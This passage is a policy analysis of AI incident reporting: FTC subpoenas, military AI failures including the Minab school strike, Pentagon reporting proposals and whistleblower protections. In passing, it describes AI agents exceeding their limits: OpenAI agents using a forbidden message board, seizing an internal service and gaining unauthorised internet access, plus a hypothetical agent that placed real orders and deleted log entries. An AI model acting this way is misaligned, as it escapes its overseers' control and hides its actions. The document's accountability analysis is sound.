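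SB 53 could make some voluntary federal guidance binding. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead of California's, but would violate state law if it chose the federal standard and failed to meet it. The October guidance might qualify if its instructions on notifying the government are strict enough, though a company would have little reason to choose it if it covered more events than California's rules do.

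### The FTC inquiry

Unlike the task force, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to produce evidence. It enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies whether or not a safety incident was reportable. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

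The inquiry could obtain facts that companies left out of their public accounts. When the FTC compels a company to hand over documents, federal law exempts them from public records requests, so the company has less reason to fear that its competitors will read them. But the FTC can use those documents in a case against the company. If a developer had advertised its tests as isolated, an internal report of months of unauthorised internet access could become evidence of deception.

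The effect on candour depends on whether the company expects the FTC to find out anyway. In the earlier example, reporting cost a developer $10 million, while silence cost $5 million on average because it carried a 10% chance of a $50 million loss. Now suppose an inquiry raises the cost of reporting to $15 million and the chance of discovery to 40%. Silence would then cost $20 million on average, so the company would do better to report. A company that expected no subpoena would have even less reason to report than before, because reporting would cost more and the chance of discovery would be no higher.

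An investigation may also lead a company to disclose the date and the victim but discourage engineers from writing a frank explanation of the cause, or to route that explanation through lawyers to claim privilege. The FTC could reduce this problem by promising not to use a voluntary report as evidence, while keeping its right to demand the underlying logs. Only Congress could also stop state officials and private plaintiffs from using the report as evidence.

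Congress has passed a law with similar protections for ordinary cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. It exempts the reports from public records requests, keeps them out of evidence in court and bars regulators from punishing a company using information they learned only from its report. Companies also do not lose legal privilege by filing.

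However, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule needed to put the mandatory part into effect was still waiting for White House review on 10 November 2026. The Act also mainly concerns organisations that suffer a cyber incident, so it would fit Hugging Face's position better than OpenAI's. To cover control incidents, Congress would need to extend both the reporting duty and the protections to developers whose own agents caused the harm. Lawmakers were still gathering evidence in early December, when the Institute for Security and Technology published *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), testimony to two House subcommittees that called on Congress to lead on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

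## AI failures inside military and intelligence systems

California, New York and the EU can demand a report from the company that built a model, but when a military or intelligence agency runs the system, the same government may hold the logs, decide what is classified, investigate the failure and defend any lawsuit. Long before AI, a case about a bomber established how far American courts defer to the government.

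### *United States v. Reynolds*

On 6 October 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 that was testing secret electronic equipment. The aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

The Secretary of the Air Force refused to hand over the documents, citing the secret mission. The Air Force's senior lawyer added that disclosure would hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment, but offered to let the widows question the survivors about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the government to produce the documents so that the court could decide whether they were privileged. The government declined, so the judge treated negligence as established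 and ruled for the widows.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and that a court must then decide whether the circumstances justify the claim. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the court should examine the claim. But once the court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege holds however great the need. The court may reach that conclusion without reading the document. The justices saw a reasonable danger that the report mentioned the secret equipment, and thought the widows should have accepted the offer to question the crew. The widows later settled for $170,000, according to the ABA Journal.

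The Air Force declassified the report in 1996. It revealed little about the mission but showed that the aircraft lacked heat shields that Air Force orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. Since then, the case has been the standard example of secrecy hiding negligence. *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*, an ABA Journal article on Barry Siegel's history of the case, takes this view. The heirs returned to the Supreme Court in 2003, alleging that the Air Force had won with false affidavits (*Cornerstone 'state secrets' ruling challenged*, 2003). Fisher (2007) criticises courts that automatically accept secrecy claims from the government, an interested party.

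The Air Force may instead have been overcautious but honest. The government denied fraud when the heirs took their case to a lower court (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004), and a federal appeals court agreed in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The court found that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as protecting details of the mission and of how a B-29 worked, without implying that the report described the secret equipment. The B-29 was still an important bomber around 1950, so officials could have worried about such details in good faith.

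That is a fair answer to the charge of lying, but it doesn't explain why the widows could not have seen the passages about heat shields. The surviving crew could describe the fire but may have known nothing about maintenance orders. A judge who had read the report could have released the passages on the cause of the fire and withheld the rest.

With AI, the cause of a failure would often be harder to separate from the secret information. The Supreme Court noted that nothing suggested the electronic equipment had caused the crash, but if a targeting model fails, the secret equipment may well be the cause.

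### Two investigations of one accident

The US armed forces often investigate a serious aircraft accident twice. The table describes the Air Force's version.

| | Safety investigation | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent another accident | Give a public account and preserve evidence for lawsuits and discipline |
| Witnesses | May speak under a promise of confidentiality | Speak on the record, and may refuse to incriminate themselves |
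| Opinion on the cause | Privileged | Published, but courts may not use it as evidence |
| Main readers | Commanders and safety staff | Families, the press, lawyers and the public |

The safety team usually starts first. It gives the second team its factual evidence, such as photographs, flight data and test results, but keeps the confidential statements and its own analysis, so the second team has to interview the witnesses again.

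Suppose a mechanic signed for an inspection without doing it. If promised confidentiality, the mechanic might admit this and add that everyone in the squadron does the same. The Air Force could then fix the practice within days. The second team would have to establish from worn parts and paperwork that the inspection was skipped, and might never learn about the rest of the squadron.

A federal appeals court upheld most of this arrangement in *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). A survivor of an Air Force bomber crash who was suing a manufacturer wanted the military's investigation report. The court protected the investigators' deliberations and the statements the Air Force had obtained by promising confidentiality, reasoning that witnesses would be less candid if lawyers could read what they said. It allowed the release of mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage, as long as this would not expose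 the protected material. The Supreme Court extended the protection to public records requests in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984).

Air Force rules also allow such promises of confidentiality to contractors that built or maintained the equipment. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could tell military investigators that it had noticed a weakness months earlier and not mentioned it. The logs would be treated like wreckage from a crash, so the second team could have them even though the developer's admission stayed private.

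This privilege can hide negligence, just as classification can, but it is less likely to because a separate team has to look for the same negligence and publish what it finds. That safeguard depends on the second team getting all the factual evidence. If the logs are classified, its members need clearances, and the public version of their report may still be missing its most important pages.

The two-investigation model was also designed for accidents. Commanders usually investigate a strike that kills civilians with a single administrative inquiry, which can lead to discipline, so an officer who approved targets without reading the files would have little reason to admit it.

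### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

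During the US strikes in Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Maven used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes.

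O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. This does not establish that an AI system chose the school, and each cause would need a different fix. If an old database still listed the building as military, better records might have prevented the strike with or without AI. If Maven displayed a warning that an officer dismissed, the officer's workload or training may matter more than the model. If the officer trusted a ranking that nobody had checked, the fault lies in how the people and the software worked together.

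Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but thought the principle that a human makes the final decision had been respected. The Next Web objects that nobody can know this without knowing how the models were used. Both companies may be right, but neither has published evidence that an outsider could check.

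The Pentagon has published even less. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said it would release a full report, but Amnesty International USA was still waiting for answers in late June (*Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed*, 2026). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN found that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, 271 days after the strike.

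Earlier cases suggest that classification alone doesn't explain the wait. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Pentagon released a censored report after 47 days. It revealed that the ship's combat computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. But the Pentagon's account omitted that the ship had been in Iranian waters, which became public only in 1992. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military took 209 days to publish a redacted report of about 3,000 pages.

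Outsiders have established that the strike on Minab happened. Amnesty and others verified that the building had been a school for years. They cannot establish the cause or test a repair, and they don't know what else is missing. A team with clearances could say much more without revealing how Maven works by publishing answers to a few questions:

- Did an AI system propose or rank the school as a target?
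- How old was the newest intelligence that the reviewers saw?
- Did the software or a person raise a warning, and did anyone respond?
- How long did a person spend on the decision?
- Has the military searched its other targets for the same error?

The pace of the strikes is weak evidence of how long each review took. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 63 officers each working an eight-hour shift could have spent half an hour on each target. The military had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, nevertheless told O'Connor that the time available for review was exceedingly small. Staffing records and logs would show how much time reviewers had for each target.

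The last question on the list may be the most important. If only one target in 1,000 rested on outdated intelligence, 13,000 targets would include about 13 such errors, and a random check of 300 targets would have only a 26% chance of finding any of them. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Amnesty says that in 2025 the Pentagon slashed its programmes for reducing civilian harm, whose staff would have been well placed to do this checking.

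Amnesty also argues that the military should have known the building was a school whether or not it used AI, so responsibility for the strike can be assigned before anyone has worked out what Claude did. Preventing a similar strike, however, does require knowing what Claude did.

Public databases have to rely on the press. The OECD's incident monitor lists the strike under the heading *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026). An AI-generated note explains that the event qualifies despite uncertainty about how the military used Claude, and the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views. A researcher who counted such entries would be including unresolved allegations in the data.

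An error by an intelligence agency could be even harder to detect. If a model wrongly merged the files of two people with the same name, an agency might watch the wrong person for years without causing any visible damage that outsiders could document. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees could find such an error only if they knew to look for it.

### Rules that stop at national security

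The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers systems built by private companies. The main legal reason for the exclusion is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If an army later lends its system to the police, the Act applies to that use.

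A developer that sells one general-purpose model to both hospitals and armies must still meet the EU AI Act's requirements for that model, including the duty to report serious incidents. But it isn't clear whether this duty covers an incident inside a military system, because the Act excludes military "AI systems" while the reporting duty applies to models.

The United States has several partial rules instead of one broad exclusion. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons and that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It covers weapons that select and attack targets, so software that recommends targets to an officer, as Maven does, mostly falls outside it, even if the officer nearly always agrees.

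In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a memorandum and a framework for AI in national security systems. The framework banned some uses and required agencies to list their high-impact uses, assess the risks and monitor the results, although senior officials could grant waivers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of all actions taken under it, so the framework's current authority is uncertain. The White House's April 2025 rules on federal agencies' use of AI exclude national security systems.

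State law is unlikely to fill the gap, since California's reporting duty doesn't apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. Lawsuits won't help much either. The widows in *Reynolds* could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but that act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat. A claim by the Minab families would probably fail before a judge had any reason to ask for the logs.

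### The proposed Pentagon programme

No federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The note describes a House subcommittee's proposal to create one inside the Pentagon, drafted for the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy.

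The draft counts an event as an AI incident if the system involved "causes or could foreseeably cause" unintended harm, exceeds its approved limits, or significantly degrades performance. The draft separately covers weaknesses that could affect a mission, create safety risks or lead to unauthorised behaviour. Both definitions apply from development through operation.

These definitions suit military failures better than the federal definition of a control incident, which requires an agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed. Public reports describe no such actions at Minab. A targeting tool that repeated old information to a trusting officer might have stayed within every limit its operator set. The House draft could cover it as unintended harm, although the Pentagon might reply that the old information, not the AI system, caused the harm. Adding "contributes to" after "causes"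 would settle most of that argument. The phrase "could foreseeably cause" already covers near misses, such as a school that an officer removes from the target list in time.

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures. The programme would favour non-punitive reporting, circulate lessons, and have procedures for handling classified and proprietary information. Brown and colleagues note that the main promise to reporters is narrow, because it guarantees only that a good-faith report will not "alone" justify adverse contract action. If a contractor reported that its model had misread 200 intelligence files, an official could confirm the errors in the Pentagon's own logs and cancel the contract on that basis. A stronger promise would protect the contractor from penalties for any error that the Pentagon learned about only because of the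 report, with exceptions for recklessness and concealment.

Brown and colleagues also suspect that companies might become reluctant to share unfinished models with the Pentagon, because the draft covers development and testing. That is plausible, but early warnings are most useful while a model is unfinished. Short, infrequent reports for minor faults would reduce the burden.

A harder problem is that the Secretary of Defense would choose the official in charge. Civilian confidential reporting works largely because the recipient has no power over the reporter, but here the Pentagon would receive reports about systems it buys and operates. Congress could let the inspector general check a sample of the reports and publish how many were received, how many are still open and how many involved civilian harm.

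The programme is not yet law and would take effect only if it is in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed a bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Congress can also apply pressure without access to the logs. According to Amnesty, the Senate committee's version limits Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon releases the Minab investigation.

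Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that a separate Senate bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and any serious weakness or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that it is material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information they have given is still accurate and complete.

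### What the supplier cannot see

A developer can't report behaviour it doesn't know about. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run AI on its classified networks. The military can control the logs on these networks, and even developer employees with clearances need a reason to read them. Under the Senate bill, a company might truthfully certify that it knew of no dangerous behaviour by its model, even if an officer on a classified network saw such behaviour every day.

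Using several suppliers makes it harder to know whose model failed. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government has acknowledged also using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, in the strikes on Iran. The government disclosed this in a lawsuit while defending Musk's data centre. It was evidently able to disclose a model's part in military operations when that helped its case, so it could presumably say whether any model played a part in targeting the school.

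A supplier can learn that its product failed without having any say over the mission. The Pentagon still has reasons to limit suppliers' access. A company that could watch every query would learn what the military planned to attack, and might try to stop it. In February, during the dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, a Pentagon spokesman said that no company would dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions (Fortune (2026)).

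When a part fails in ordinary military equipment, staff can already file a deficiency report, which goes to the manufacturer for investigation. A version for AI could state which model was running, what kind of task it had, what went wrong and whether a safeguard detected the problem. Ortega likewise suggests letting customers and companies that build on a model report incidents, though the proposed regime otherwise relies on developers to notify the government.

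The developer would need to reproduce the failure without the secret data. Suppose a model ignored the date on an old intelligence file. The military could write 500 invented files in which a building had changed its use, and the developer could measure how often the model missed the change. If it missed 60 before a repair and three afterwards, its error rate on this test would have fallen from 12% to 0.6%. The invented files might lack whatever caused the error in the real one, so staff with clearances would also have to test the repaired model on the original file.

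The law gives suppliers mixed reasons to ask for deficiency reports. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some design-defect lawsuits if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of any dangers it knew about that the government did not. Because this last condition covers only known dangers, a supplier that learns of fewer dangers has fewer to disclose. If Congress offered AI developers similar protection, it could require them to request deficiency reports regularly and act on them.

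A supplier may be unable to clear its name because the privilege in *Reynolds* belongs to the government, and a private company can neither claim nor waive it. After the Navy cancelled their contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft, two manufacturers argued that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth that they needed to build it. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that no court could judge this defence without exposing secrets, and granted neither side relief. An AI developer that blamed the military for giving its model outdated intelligence could end up in the same position.

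A developer's fix may not reach the military system that failed, even if the fix works. The military may have to test and approve a new version before installing it on a classified network, so an older model could stay in use there for months after civilian customers had moved on. Only the military would know whether anyone was still using the faulty version.

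## Employees who report secret evidence

When a developer or its military customer leaves something out of an incident report, some of its employees usually know. People at OpenAI saw agents using a forbidden message board in late May 2026, about eight weeks before the company's first public statement on the Hugging Face breach. Whether an employee may lawfully hand over such evidence depends on what kind of secrecy covers it and who receives it.

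### The trade secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects some employees who disclose a company's trade secrets to report wrongdoing. Under GovInfo's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, section 1833 of title 18 of the US Code, an employee is immune from federal and state trade secret claims if the disclosure meets three conditions:

- It goes to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
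- The employee makes it in confidence.
- Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

An employee may also put a trade secret in a court filing if the filing is under seal. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* counts contractors and consultants as employees and requires employers to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't mention it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee. The immunity does not excuse unlawful acts such as accessing files without authorisation.

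The immunity would not cover an engineer who took a log to METR without the company's permission, because METR's staff are neither government officials nor the engineer's lawyers. It also would not cover an engineer who took the log to an industry-run exchange such as SAFE. A reporting centre inside NIST would qualify because its staff would be federal officials.

Immunity doesn't necessarily prevent a lawsuit against the employee. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. The judge treated the immunity as a defence that needed supporting facts, refused to dismiss the case at the outset and ordered the return of the documents.

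A larger problem is that dangerous conduct can be legal. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. An employee might have thought this reckless, but it is hard to name a law it broke. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had warned the government about the test environment before the breach.

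State AI laws narrow this gap somewhat. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who thinks the company has broken its own framework can therefore point to a suspected legal violation. As with the audits in Illinois, this helps less when a company's framework commits it to little.

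### What California, New York and the EU protect

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting, or using contracts to stop them. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues object that the second test uses the law's very high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who makes a report.

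These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training software and sees an alarming log may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. "Illusion" seems too strong, because California's general labour law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but it offers little to someone worried about a danger that breaks no law.

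New York's general labour law is broader because it also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone broke a law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

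In the EU, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has run an anonymous channel since November 2025. Unlike the American laws above, the directive also protects employees who go public, including to the press, if the authorities have not acted within three months (six in some cases), if the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities might be colluding with the company. It shields employees from trade secret claims if the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

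The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and it too covers only reports of a breach of law. It would probably give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco, who could send a report to the AI Office but would be unlikely to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. After the press reported on the agreements, the company released former employees from the promise.

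In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A month later, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators. The commission bars companies from obstructing tips about securities violations. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

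A confidentiality agreement covers secrets, but a promise not to criticise also covers opinions about public facts. Suppose a company publishes an incident report that doesn't mention that an alarm was ignored, and a newspaper later reveals it. A former employee who had signed only a confidentiality agreement could then say the report was misleading, but one who had promised never to criticise the company could not, even though the facts were no longer secret.

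### The federal AI bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of the gap for legal but dangerous conduct. It defines an "AI violation" to include a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone responsible inside the company, and would need only a reasonable belief that they were right.

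An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department took longer than 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration.

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and it does not amend the trade secret immunity. If an employee disclosed a trade secret to report a danger that broke no law, the company might argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill's protections therefore did not apply. A judge could well reject this argument, but adding a sentence that extends the immunity to every report the bill protects would settle the question.

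The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support the bill, but the committee responsible for it does not appear to have acted on it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, so the text has a better chance of becoming law. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own protections for whistleblowers.

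Employees can pressure Congress without revealing secrets. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly and warned that AI could threaten human survival. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report that the resignation was a major reason for talks on a bipartisan Senate safety bill. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A public warning also gives outsiders nothing they can use to check a particular incident.

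### Classified evidence

The trade secret immunity does not authorise anyone to disclose classified information. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies have a separate route to Congress, which the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act set up in 1998. They can use it for an "urgent concern", which includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, and lying to Congress about such an activity. Disagreements over public policy do not count. The usual steps are:

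1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the complaint does not get through, the employee may contact the committees directly, after giving notice and following instructions for keeping the information secure.

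This route can fail even when the inspector general supports the employee. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found it credible and urgent. The Justice Department advised that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity, so the acting director did not forward it within the seven days. The inspector general then told the committees about the complaint, and they received it on 25 September, more than three weeks late.

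A wrongly merged intelligence file, or an AI agent that evaded its limits during an intelligence operation, could be an urgent concern if the consequences were serious. Most military AI failures would not qualify, because they don't involve intelligence work. For these, employees of defence contractors can rely on section 4701 of title 10, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Contractor employees*. It bars reprisals against employees who report gross mismanagement of a contract, a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, or company employees who investigate misconduct.

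Section 4701 excludes work for intelligence agencies, where a different law forbids reprisals but gives contractors no right to sue. A Senate bill, S. 4631, would remove the exclusion and, according to the text on congress.wiki (2026), allow discipline for officials who ask a contractor to retaliate. The Senate passed it in May 2026. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that the House passed a version that does not cover intelligence contractors. On 30 November the House debated the Senate's bill but postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

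Losing a security clearance can end a career in classified work. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. An employee can appeal within the agency and then to a panel of inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Courts rarely review revocations because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Egan*.

Someone who gives classified information to a journalist has no comparable protection. The Espionage Act contains no public interest defence, and judges have generally not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. In 2018, a court sentenced Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a news site a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

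Federal employees have stronger protection when their information is unclassified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. The court held that he kept his protection because only a regulation made the information secret. But in September, Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the Trump administration had been considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements for federal staff.

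### An engineer and forty deleted orders

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance works for the developer of the air force's ordering agent. The agent's log has forty gaps in its numbering, and another record shows forty real orders. Someone has marked the event "harmless: dummy orders". The engineer thinks it was a control incident, because nobody told the agent to place real orders or delete them.

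| Recipient | May the engineer tell them? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or company investigator | Yes, if they have clearances and need to know | The person who marked the event harmless may handle the complaint |
| Air force official who manages the contract | Yes | The official may also want to avoid delays |
| Pentagon inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel | The inquiry may take months |
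| Congress | Yes, but classified details only through secure arrangements with people allowed to receive them | Staff may lack the expertise to judge the log |
| Intelligence committees, as an urgent concern | Probably not, since ordering parts is not an intelligence activity | The complaint loses time on the wrong route |
| California's attorney general | Only unclassified facts | The contract may override SB 53 |
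| The engineer's own lawyer | Only unclassified facts, unless the lawyer is cleared for the case | The engineer may misjudge what is classified |
| A journalist | Not classified facts | Prosecution, and loss of clearance and job |

Section 4701 protects the engineer most clearly if the complaint fits one of its categories. If the company told the air force that no real orders had gone out, it may have broken the law on false statements. The engineer should say so in the complaint, because a complaint that "the agent is unsafe" would be much weaker.

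The engineer should not take any classified record home. Even handwritten notes about the log could be classified, so they should be kept on an approved system. The engineer can keep ordinary employment records, such as performance reviews, in case of a later dispute over retaliation. If the evidence is only a trade secret, it would be sensible for the engineer to hand over as little as possible, and only material they can already open for work.

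A good logging system makes copying the evidence largely unnecessary. The engineer can give the inspector general the numbers of the missing entries and the name of the second record. If the developer sends hashes of the log to someone outside the company every day, the inspector general can also check whether anyone has changed the log since. The engineer should use the complaint to request an order preserving the evidence, because a company that considers an event harmless has little reason to keep the files.

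The engineer might be wrong, perhaps because the air force had approved a live trial under another contract that the engineer had no need to know about. An inspector general could find this out in an afternoon, with little harm to anyone. If the engineer had gone to a newspaper, the air force could not have corrected the story without confirming classified facts.

Anonymity is also difficult to protect. If the system records who opens each file and only four people opened the reported log, the company can guess who complained, even if the inspector general never reveals a name.

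### How well insiders can test completeness

Insiders are well placed to notice what a report leaves out. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the June alert. But each employee sees only part of the company, and secrecy makes that part smaller.

Suppose k employees know about a hidden incident, and each has an independent chance r of reporting it to someone outside. The chance that at least one does so is

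1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

| Employees who know | If each has a 5% chance of reporting | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | Over 99% |

In the starting example of the earlier calculation, a company gained by reporting an incident if the chance of discovery was at least 20%. If three people know about the incident, a 5% chance that each will report it is not enough to reach that threshold, but a 10% chance is. Better protection for employees could therefore persuade a company to disclose an incident before any of them complained.

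Colleagues share a manager and may each expect somebody else to speak up, so their decisions to report are not really independent, and the larger figures in the table are too optimistic. When only a handful of people have access to a classified project, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that its incident reports are complete.

An auditor could learn more from employees by asking them directly. Once a year, the auditor could show staff the confidential list of incidents, or the part each person is cleared to see, and ask them to state in writing whether they know of any serious incident that is missing. An employee who wanted to hide something would then have to lie instead of keeping quiet. If 1,000 people answered and 2% raised false alarms, the auditor would have 20 false claims to check, each about a specific event.

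Leaks are a more serious risk than mistakes, since a file that proves negligence may also explain how to carry out an attack. A thief could also pose as a whistleblower. Both risks are smaller when the employee leaves the evidence in place and tells an inspector where it is.

Retaliation is hard to prove because the employer can usually give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive who lost her job at OpenAI in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and gave a different reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The federal AI bill would use the rules of proof from aviation, so an employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the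 person anyway.

Those rules may not help an engineer on a classified project. If the government claimed the state secrets privilege recognized in *Reynolds*, the engineer might not be able to show a judge the log that proved the complaint was justified.
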